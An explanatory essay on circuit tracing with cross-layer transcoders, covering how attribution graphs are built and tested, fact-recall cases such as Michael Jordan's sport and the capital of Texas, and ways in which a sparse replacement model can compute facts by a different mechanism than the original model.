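Most of a CLT's features are inactive on any one prompt, and an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weights are. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and records how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, so it leaves out connections that play no part in the answer. Ameisen and colleagues used such graphs to trace how one model gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball".

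### Building a graph

Building an attribution graph starts with the replacement model, the original model with a trained CLT in place of its MLP layers. On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the version with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a 59% match for a CLT with about 590,000 features, trained on GPT-2 small.

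A copy that disagrees with the original this often can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, the scales used in normalisation, and the CLT's error at every layer and position:

$$e^{\ell} = m^{\ell} - \hat m^{\ell}.$$

They then hold all three fixed. Adding $e^{\ell}$ to the CLT's prediction restores the original MLP output, so the corrected copy's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the copy works the same way as the model, because the error terms would produce it even if the CLT's features were meaningless.

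The graph of this corrected copy has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from the output of $s$ to the input of $t$, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, so a feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows their effects but not their causes.

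Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. For each node, they multiply the weights along every path to the output and add the products to get an influence score. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges.

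A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". They tried automatic methods, but none covered every grouping they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that the manual work takes one to two hours per graph. The boxes in a published diagram are therefore a researcher's summary, and a box with a short label may contain a dozen features that behave differently from one another on other prompts.

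### How much the error nodes carry

Small errors add up along a path. Suppose an invented graph for the Jordan prompt has just two features, one for the name and one for basketball, and each node receives its input in these shares:

| Node | Input from tokens and features | Input from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan feature | 80% from the name tokens | 20% |
| Basketball feature | 70% from the Jordan feature | 30% |
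| Output "basketball" | 60% from the basketball feature, 30% from the Jordan feature | 10% |

The Jordan feature's influence on the output is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.72$. The name tokens account for 80% of that, or about 58% of the answer. The other 42% originates at error nodes, although no node gets more than 30% of its input from errors.

Ameisen and colleagues measure both aspects. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens, which is 0.58 in this example. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence. It is about 0.82 here. One of their real graphs, for a prompt whose next word is "telephone", has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on that answer starts at error nodes. With a separate transcoder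 for each layer, completeness was nearly the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

Part of the difference comes from path length. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Errors have fewer places to enter when there are fewer steps. Paths in CLT graphs are short partly because one feature can write to many layers, so they don't show that the original model needs only two or three steps.

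### Testing a graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use each graph to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. They multiply the activations in a supernode by some factor, often −1, and add the resulting change to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the remaining layers with attention patterns still frozen.

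This procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects. If the graph has a direct edge from one feature to another and both lie within the changed layers, changing the first must change the second by the predicted amount. Only the effects further along provide evidence about the model. The researchers also choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features well below zero to change the answer. They suspect they need such large changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

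Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A stricter test compared the effects of making the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a whole path from name to answer.

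### The Michael Jordan graph

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. One of the graph's two main paths to this answer starts at the words "plays" and "sport", which activate features for sport in general and features that promote naming a sport. These features raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports together.

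The other path starts at the name, with a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities that activates features for discussion of basketball. Those features raise the score of "basketball" and have negative edges to "football". The negative edges help separate the two answers, since the first path promotes both.

The Michael Jordan supernode and another for phrases such as "sport of" also have some direct edges to the output that bypass the basketball features. Attention heads carry the output of these supernodes to the final position, where it raises the logit for "basketball" without activating another feature. Anthropic researchers had seen similar direct effects in their 2024 work on athletes.

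The name end of the graph is much less tidy than the diagram suggests. The Michael Jordan supernode combines several kinds of feature:

- features sensitive to "Michael";
- a layer-1 feature that has already identified the pair "Michael Jordan";
- features for other celebrities;
- features that respond to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy".

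Ameisen and colleagues write that "a complex set of mechanisms seems to be involved" in adding information about Jordan at his surname, and they note that the neuron study of Pythia had found the same. They don't claim to have found one entity feature that retrieves one fact.

The layer-1 feature is the closest match to the sparse account. The model has no MLP in layer 0, so this feature recognises the full name in one step, at the first MLP. In Pythia 2.8B, most of the nonlinear effect on the answer came through neurons whose input already depended on both names. The two results concern different models, but they could describe the same process, because a single layer-1 CLT feature can represent recognition that the model completes gradually.

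The interventions support the overall layout. Suppressing either the sport supernode or the Michael Jordan supernode had a large effect on the score of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other supernode, as expected if the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features between the name and the output also had a large effect. These results are good evidence that the model uses those feature directions to answer. They don't show how the original neurons map the name to basketball, because each test changed a whole group of features. The prompt also came from a curated set used to develop the method, and few athletes are as famous as Jordan.

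### Two lookups for the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a prompt that seems to need two facts: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the whole answer.

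The graph contains two lookups. In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the same kind of step as retrieving an athlete's sport. In the second, the Texas features and features that promote naming a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". The model also uses a more direct association that skips this chain.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for the word "capital", the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features stayed largely the same. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model output words that weren't capitals.

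The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers took the California features from the graph for an Oakland version of the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this prompt's circuit.

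The evidence is better for the second lookup, from state to capital, than for the first, from city to state. Some of the fall in the Texas features after inhibiting Dallas may follow automatically from a direct edge. The change in output from Austin to Sacramento is harder to explain without a step that takes a state and returns its capital, although the injected California features might also promote "Sacramento" themselves. Neither test shows how the model carries out this step. It could use one dedicated unit or thousands of shared neurons, and the swap would work either way as long as the model represents the state as a direction that later layers read.

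Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the Dallas prompt as one of the successes. For some factual questions, the graph omits the lookup. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a three-option question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the tokens after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model selected the option through its attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

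### Several weak paths to one answer

Both graphs have parallel paths where a simple account of recall would have a single chain. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai et al., 2024) had already reported something similar in how models recall facts about a subject. On a small dataset, it identified several distinct mechanisms that each pushed the model towards the right answer. None was enough alone, but their sum was much more robust. The paper calls this the "additive motif".

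An invented example uses two paths from the Jordan graph to show how a sum can identify the right answer when neither path does so alone. The first path raises the score of everything associated with Jordan, and the second raises the score of every sport, so Jordan's sport gets a boost from both.

| Contribution | Basketball | Chicago | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the name | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| From "plays the sport of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
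| Sum | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If these are the only three candidates, softmax gives basketball a probability of 49% from the name alone and 47% from the relation alone, tied with a wrong answer each time. Adding the two paths' scores raises this to 84%, because basketball is the only word that both paths promote.

The agreement between the two kinds of study is encouraging, but part of it follows from how transformers and attribution graphs are built. In any transformer, the score of an output word is, apart from normalisation, a sum of contributions from different components, and an attribution graph also makes every step before a threshold linear. The graph would therefore show contributions adding up whatever the model was doing. The interventions on the Jordan prompt support two more informative findings, that the contributions come from different parts of the prompt and that removing one leaves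 the other mostly intact.

Additive recall also makes a stored fact harder to find. In the Dallas graph, deleting the link from Dallas to Texas would leave the shortcut in place, so the model might still answer "Austin". A graph can therefore show a readable lookup that contributes to the answer but isn't necessary for it.

### Replications on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have since rebuilt the method on models with public weights. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from five organisations, describes Circuit Tracer, an open library that first supported Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later added Qwen3-4B. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the Gemma-2-2B graph again had Texas features that activated "say Austin" features, along with shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The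 paper also reports that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

Patel and colleagues ran the largest test of the two-step pattern. They wrote 100 prompts about capitals for Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They pruned each graph to its 40 to 80 most influential nodes, then had GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups. It found a group for the right state or country on 97 prompts. On two others, the features were present but GPT-5 mini missed them, and on the remaining one, the pruned graph had no such features.

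Patel and colleagues then changed those groups in Gemma. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it, including on prompts that the model had answered wrongly. These results show that the intermediate step occurs well beyond one well-chosen example. However, the test covers only easy geography, and GPT-5 mini saw the prompt and the model's top three predictions while choosing the groups, which may have helped it recognise the expected step. The researchers also ran the same prompts using the model's own neurons as the units.

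Other groups have tried to base the labels on measurements. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo have a language model write four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then group Gemma's features by how the features respond to these new prompts.

#### Changing a fact under a fixed copy

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, tested how a graph changes when the stored fact is edited. They used MEMIT, a method that rewrites a fact by slightly changing the weights of several MLP layers. One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2-2B. They built graphs before and after the edit with the same CLT, which had been trained to imitate the unedited model.

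At the first edited layer, the input is the same as before, so the CLT makes the same prediction. If $m'$ is the new MLP output, the new error is

$$e' = m' - \hat m = (m' - m) + e.$$

The whole change in the layer's output goes into the error node. The CLT's features in later layers can respond to the changed input, but no feature path in the graph explains where the change came from.

The results fit this. In 20 single-edit trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including rephrased ones, and hardly changed on prompts about other subjects. Completeness fell by only about 0.06. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the replacement score was 0.49. Retraining the CLT on the edited model with general encyclopedia text didn't restore the score, perhaps because so little of that text was about the edited fact. A CLT therefore holds its own copy of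 the facts it has learned, and that copy can go out of date while the graph still shows the model's new answer.

The edited graphs were still partly readable. Some of the features that appeared or disappeared were for the history and geography of the old and new cities. But the changes were widespread. Across 500 edits, 14% of the feature nodes in a graph became more active and about 3% became less active, in both cases by a larger margin than the researchers saw on control prompts.

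Changing one feature at a time in the unedited model rarely affected the answer, which Friedman and Song attribute to a concept being split over several features. Changing a group of features worked better. They ranked the features that appeared after an edit by their change in activity and influence, then activated the top 5% together. This raised the score of the new answer by about 10 units, compared with 6 for a group of the same size chosen only by influence. The two groups suppressed the old answer about equally well. Each result uses the intervention strength and range of layers that worked best for that group, so these are the effects under favourable settings.

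### From one prompt to the whole table

An attribution graph for Michael Jordan covers only one pairing of an athlete with a sport. A graph for Babe Ruth would have different name features and different edges, which Jordan's graph gives no way to predict. *The Circuits Research Landscape* compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which are records of one run of a program, and notes that they can't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

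Goodfire encountered this problem on a task that follows a rule, predicting a later year in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One influential feature contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were in the range 06 to 14. From the graph for 1711 alone, a researcher could easily have mistaken it for part of a general greater-than circuit.

Reading the whole table requires weights that are the same on every prompt. The weight $V_{st}$ from the last section meets this condition for two features at the same token position, so it could in principle cover the step from a name to a sport at the player's surname. The later step, from the surname to the end of the prompt, passes through attention heads, and its strength depends on where those heads attend. A complete table would need a separate set of weights for each route through the heads.

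#### Why chance connections hide the real ones

Many of the fixed weights have no function. Ameisen and colleagues call them interference weights, and they arise because millions of features can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions.

As a rough calculation, suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the vectors are random with length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If one basketball feature is compared with 10 million earlier features, nearly 7,000 of them will have a weight above 0.05 by chance alone, and the largest will be about 0.08. A true weight of 0.05 from a Michael Jordan feature therefore can't be identified by its size.

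The model can tolerate most of these connections. A feature for a chemical term may have a large accidental weight to the basketball feature, but this does no harm if the chemical feature is never active in text about sport and is too weak to activate the basketball feature elsewhere. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that avoiding the problem of accidental weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

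#### Filtering by what occurs together

The correction that Ameisen and colleagues tried, which ranks connections partly by how often their features occur together, has the formula

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. (TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) If two features never occur together, the result is zero, so the accidental connection from chemistry disappears.

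For a table of facts, the formula also penalises rare entries. Suppose the basketball feature is active on 10,000 tokens of the sample, always with activation 1. A Michael Jordan feature is active on 100 of them and a feature for a little-known player on one, both with activation 4, and both have a fixed weight of 0.5. The corrected weights are

$$\frac{4 \times 100}{10{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.02 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4 \times 1}{10{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.0002.$$

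The CLT stores both facts equally strongly, but the formula makes the second look a hundred times weaker. The formula also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time.

Restricting the set of features worked better for addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the fixed weights between these features made sense. Features for particular digits fed intermediate features such as "6 + 9", which fed features for sums ending in 5. The researchers could check each feature against every problem, which exposed several labels they had got wrong when relying on examples from ordinary text.

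The same approach could work for athletes, with a list of players in place of the additions. Arithmetic features are more reusable, though, since one "6 + 9" feature applies to every problem whose numbers end in those digits. A feature for Michael Jordan applies only to him, so even a clean set of weights might need a separate entry for each player.

#### Interference in the model's own weights

A better CLT may not remove the problem. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrated an interference weight inside a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Its authors believe this is the first such demonstration outside toy models. They attribute the weight to superposition because they would not expect training to make it large if each connection could be set separately.

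The Transformer Circuits Thread note uses two measures to sort the connections. Effectiveness estimates how much a connection's weight affects the function the model computes. Helpfulness measures how removing that weight alone changes the loss, and the researchers calculated it for only a subset of the weights. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so a researcher who reads only the largest weights can miss important connections and include others that make the model slightly worse. Checking a player-to-sport link in a table of facts this way would require text that mentions the player, and most players appear in very little text.

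## How a sparse copy can compute the same facts by a different mechanism

A complete table of weights from players to sports would describe the transcoder, but it would describe the model only if both compute the sport in the same way. Olah traces the risk that they differ to 2024, when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which model what a vector represents, to transcoders, which model a computation. He writes that he underestimated this change at the time.

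An SAE's description of a vector fits that vector regardless of what produced it. But a transcoder describes a function, and many different functions give the same outputs on the inputs available for comparison. A transcoder can therefore have almost no error on ordinary text and still be wrong on inputs unlike that text.

### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy model is a network that replaces each entry of its input with its absolute value. This takes two ReLU neurons per entry:

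$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Most entries in the training data are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data recovered the network's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then added one special input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and repeated it until it made up 5% of the data. The network stayed the same, but the transcoder grew a new feature, which adds

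$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $s$ is a scale and $b$ a threshold. This "datapoint feature" reads the first three entries together, activates when the input resembles $p$, and writes $p$. The transcoder's features for the three separate entries also rotated, so that they were inactive on $p$. Nothing in the network corresponds to the new feature, because the network treats every entry independently.

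As an invented example of what can go wrong, let $s = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the copy's feature for the first entry be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, with matching features for the second and third. The table gives the first three entries of each input and output.

| Input | Original's output | Copy's output | Active units, original | Active units, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
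| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The copy is correct on single entries, which are common in sparse data. It is also correct on the repeated input, where it uses one unit instead of three. It fails completely on a pair of entries, but if pairs are rare enough, this failure barely raises the average error.

A transcoder learns a datapoint feature only if its training data contains a repeated input and its loss rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. A rough calculation suggests why. If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the datapoint feature lowers the loss by $2\lambda$ every time the repeated input $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the average reduction is $2\lambda r$, which can offset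 the loss from extra errors on other inputs.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The outputs on $p$ can't expose the copy, but its response to small changes can. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, at a given input. For the first three entries at $p$, the original and the invented copy have the Jacobians

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

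If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) and the copy outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In the copy, each output depends on two inputs that don't affect it in the original.

For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is the sum of $v_i k_i^{\top}$ over the active neurons, where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are a neuron's input and output weights. It therefore reflects both the weights and which neurons are active together. The Jacobian stays the same if you reorder the neurons, or if you double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, because these changes to the weight matrices don't affect what the layer computes.

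Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2.$$

The subscript $F$ means the penalty sums the squares of all entries. Computing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, so he multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three repeated entries stayed slightly rotated.

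One reason not to expect the same success in a language model is that a transcoder can match the slopes without matching the mechanism, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so a penalty on total activation does little to discourage them, but they contribute steep slopes. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, reduces this problem.

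Superposition causes the other difficulty. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it makes the layer sensitive to those other features too. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. He regards the small ones as side effects of sharing neurons that a good description should leave out, so a perfect match might not be desirable. He asks readers to treat the whole note like early results shared at a lab meeting.

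### What repetition could mean for a famous name

Both conditions hold when researchers train a transcoder on ordinary text, which mentions Michael Jordan often. An "is Michael Jordan" feature could therefore reflect how often his name appears in the transcoder's training data rather than how the MLP handles it. This is an inference from the toy model, not a demonstrated result.

The repeated input in the toy model is always the same vector, while the vector for a name varies with its context. This variation is smallest in early layers, which mostly process nearby words, so early entity features, such as the layer-1 feature for "Michael Jordan" in the attribution graph, are the most exposed to this problem.

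Suppose a faithful description of the MLP's response to a player's name needs five active features, and an entity feature can replace them with one. This removes four active features per mention for every player, so the total reduction is 1,000 times as large for a name that appears 1,000 times as often. The sparse copy would then learn entity features for famous players but not for obscure ones, even if the MLP processed all the names in the same way. The same pattern would appear if the model itself had dedicated units for famous players. Olah notes that models very likely do memorise some inputs, in which case a datapoint feature is a correct description.

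Jacobians could help tell these cases apart. Suppose Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan share a neuron in the original layer, while the copy has a separate AND gate for each player. At the input "Michael Jordan", both layers output basketball. If the "first name is Tim" direction grows slightly, the shared neuron's activation rises, but the copy's Jordan feature doesn't change. This difference is visible at Jordan's own name, without testing any invented player. But under Olah's argument about superposition, it would count as a side effect. Whether the copy is unfaithful then depends on whether the goal is to describe the neuron or the facts it stores.

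Korznikov and colleagues trained a small sparse language model on simple stories. Its true units are known, so it can be used to partly address this question. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of its MLP layers, which has 8,192 neurons and allows 8 to be active at once, and gave both dictionaries the same width and sparsity as the layer. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and with other training variants.

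By comparison, random vectors would score about 0.24 with this many candidates in 256 dimensions. The transcoder therefore recovered much of the real mechanism and did so better than the method that only models representation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that having to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs rules out many convenient but false solutions.

However, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder matched the original layer's units much less closely than its outputs, where the error was only 1%. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the original layer was sparse and the researchers gave the transcoder exactly the right number of features.

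### Two steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge in another way, by skipping a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network that they wired by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first MLP layer has four neurons, two for each XOR:

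$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines their results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$. The sum is therefore 2 when both XORs are true, and $i$ equals 1 only in that case. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

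Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly, but it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table that used eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected cases in which one XOR was false.

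Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The second transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does.

A researcher can expose the CLT's mistake by changing the original network. On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the answer is 1. Setting $e$ to zero changes the answer to 0, because the second layer needs both intermediate results. The CLT has no connection from $e$ to $i$, so its graph predicts that the answer will stay at 1.

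#### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT's loss favours this shortcut. Once a feature is active, writing to later layers through additional decoder vectors hardly raises the penalty, because the penalty depends on the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors.

For example, suppose a feature with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of five layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. If five separate features each wrote one of these vectors instead, their lengths would add up to 5. The tanh function widens the gap. With $c$ set to 1, the penalties are as follows.

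| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ |
| One feature writing to five layers | $\tanh(\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.98$ |
| Five features writing to one layer each | $5\tanh(1) \approx 3.81$ |

Writing to four more layers adds only 0.22 to the single feature's sparsity penalty. In a CLT that instead fixes the number of active features, extra decoders add no penalty.

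This saving is harmless when a model builds up one feature over several layers, which is the case CLTs are designed for. But the loss rewards the shortcut equally when a later layer transforms an earlier result into something new. Lange and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two cases. If an early layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's output, the model is computing in steps rather than only adding to the same feature.

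A lookup table can need many more features than a calculation. A table for four binary inputs has 16 rows, but one for 20 inputs has more than a million, which is a reason to expect a CLT to learn the real steps in larger problems. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup shortcuts may be infeasible there. This argument is weaker for facts about athletes, because each athlete's sport is mostly arbitrary. Any lookup method must store something about every athlete, so a one-step table doesn't need to be much longer than a two-step one.

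### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs move computation into early layers, more features should be active in those layers. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features on average as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly on the sum of all layers' losses, had about the same number of active features in every layer.

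They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using an existing CLT and an existing set of per-layer transcoders. Across dozens of prompts, they summed the positive edge weights from each layer's features. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily through the network, while with the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Both results fit the shortcut explanation but don't establish it. A CLT that correctly merged repeated copies of a feature would also represent it once, at the earliest layer, leaving less for later layers to reconstruct. The Gemma comparison used dictionaries from different groups, so other differences in training could contribute to its result.

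#### The MIT licence

The choice of dictionary can matter a lot, as one example shows. The MIT licence, a standard text for open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with close to 100% probability.

In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features are active at "or". One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, including "build" and "bake". Both groups promote "sell". In this account, the model combines ordinary grammar with a small amount of memorised information about the licence.

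The CLT graph has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active on the commas in this particular list. Both receive most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, many of which only identify a token. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. They interpret this graph as showing that the model simply looks up a memorised text.

The verb features seem to affect Gemma's predictions. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence that the researchers had made up. This is fairly good evidence that the model has a general direction for the verb form and that the CLT graph omits it. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the per-layer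 account. The true circuit is unknown, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use a shallow table and that some of the steps shown by the per-layer transcoders might not exist in the model.

In an online discussion of the work, however, Lange mentioned that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, even though these should be the simplest, and that the researchers couldn't explain why. A CLT that favours lookup tables might be expected to do well on them. He gave no figures, and a memorised sequence such as a long licence text differs from a fact about a person, but his remark is a reason to be careful about relying on CLT graphs for memorised facts in particular.

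### From a name to a sport in one step

This kind of shortcut could plausibly arise in the lookup of an athlete's sport. In Pythia 2.8B, cutting the connections between MLP layers 2 to 6 damaged the lookup, so the layers seem to build on one another. A CLT could represent this lookup with a feature that reads the name at layer 2 and writes the sport to the outputs of all five layers. Its outputs could be correct, but its graph would show a direct path from the name's tokens to the sport.

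Cutting the connection from layer 2 to layer 5 in the original model can help distinguish the two descriptions. If the short path is real, layer 5 should still make its contribution without input from layer 2. If layer 5 transforms an intermediate result, the cut should reduce its contribution. The Pythia experiments weakly favour the second prediction. The Michael Jordan graph comes from a different model, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Running the same cuts on a model that also has a CLT would be a more direct test.

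Pythia may well do both. The baseball neuron partly amplifies a signal that already points towards baseball, and a CLT could fairly merge that amplification into one feature. But most of the non-linear effect reaches the probe through neurons whose input already depends on the whole name. If that input is a code for the athlete and not an early version of the sport, merging these neurons' effect into one feature would omit a real step of the computation.

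Something similar may happen when a CLT reduces the chain of Copenhagen features to features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforced each other. This reinforcement is missing from the CLT graph. If it occurs in the model, the CLT graph leaves out part of how the model gets from a city to its country.

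### How far a copy can drift

Olah argues that per-layer transcoders can diverge only so far from the original model's mechanism, because each one has to predict, in a single nonlinear step, what its layer adds to the residual stream. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same contents in memory after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. The absolute-value example shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single step, but it can't merge two layers into one.

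A CLT has more freedom, but it also has to match the output of every layer, which Ameisen and colleagues hoped would keep it close to the original. The CLT for the XOR network matched both layers perfectly but still skipped the second step, because a first-layer feature could write the second layer's output directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence in the same direction in two open CLTs, where features that wrote more of their output to later layers tended to match the model's own neurons less closely.

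Lange and colleagues suggest two changes to training that might help. One is to penalize the sum of the decoder vectors' separate lengths, so that writing to five layers is penalized five times as much as writing to one. The other is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They hadn't tested either idea. One reader who tried the separate lengths on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

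Interventions on the original model are the main check available today, but not all of them can show how many steps a lookup takes. Suppressing the whole Michael Jordan group lowers the score for basketball whether the lookup takes one step or five. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to cut the connection between two layers while leaving the rest of their effects in place, as the Pythia team did.

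#### What faithfulness should mean

Readers of the work on the XOR network disagreed about how much a skipped step matters. One argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and asked for an input with values other than +1 and −1 on which the CLT fails. Lange replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so comparing their answers would not reveal that they use different methods.

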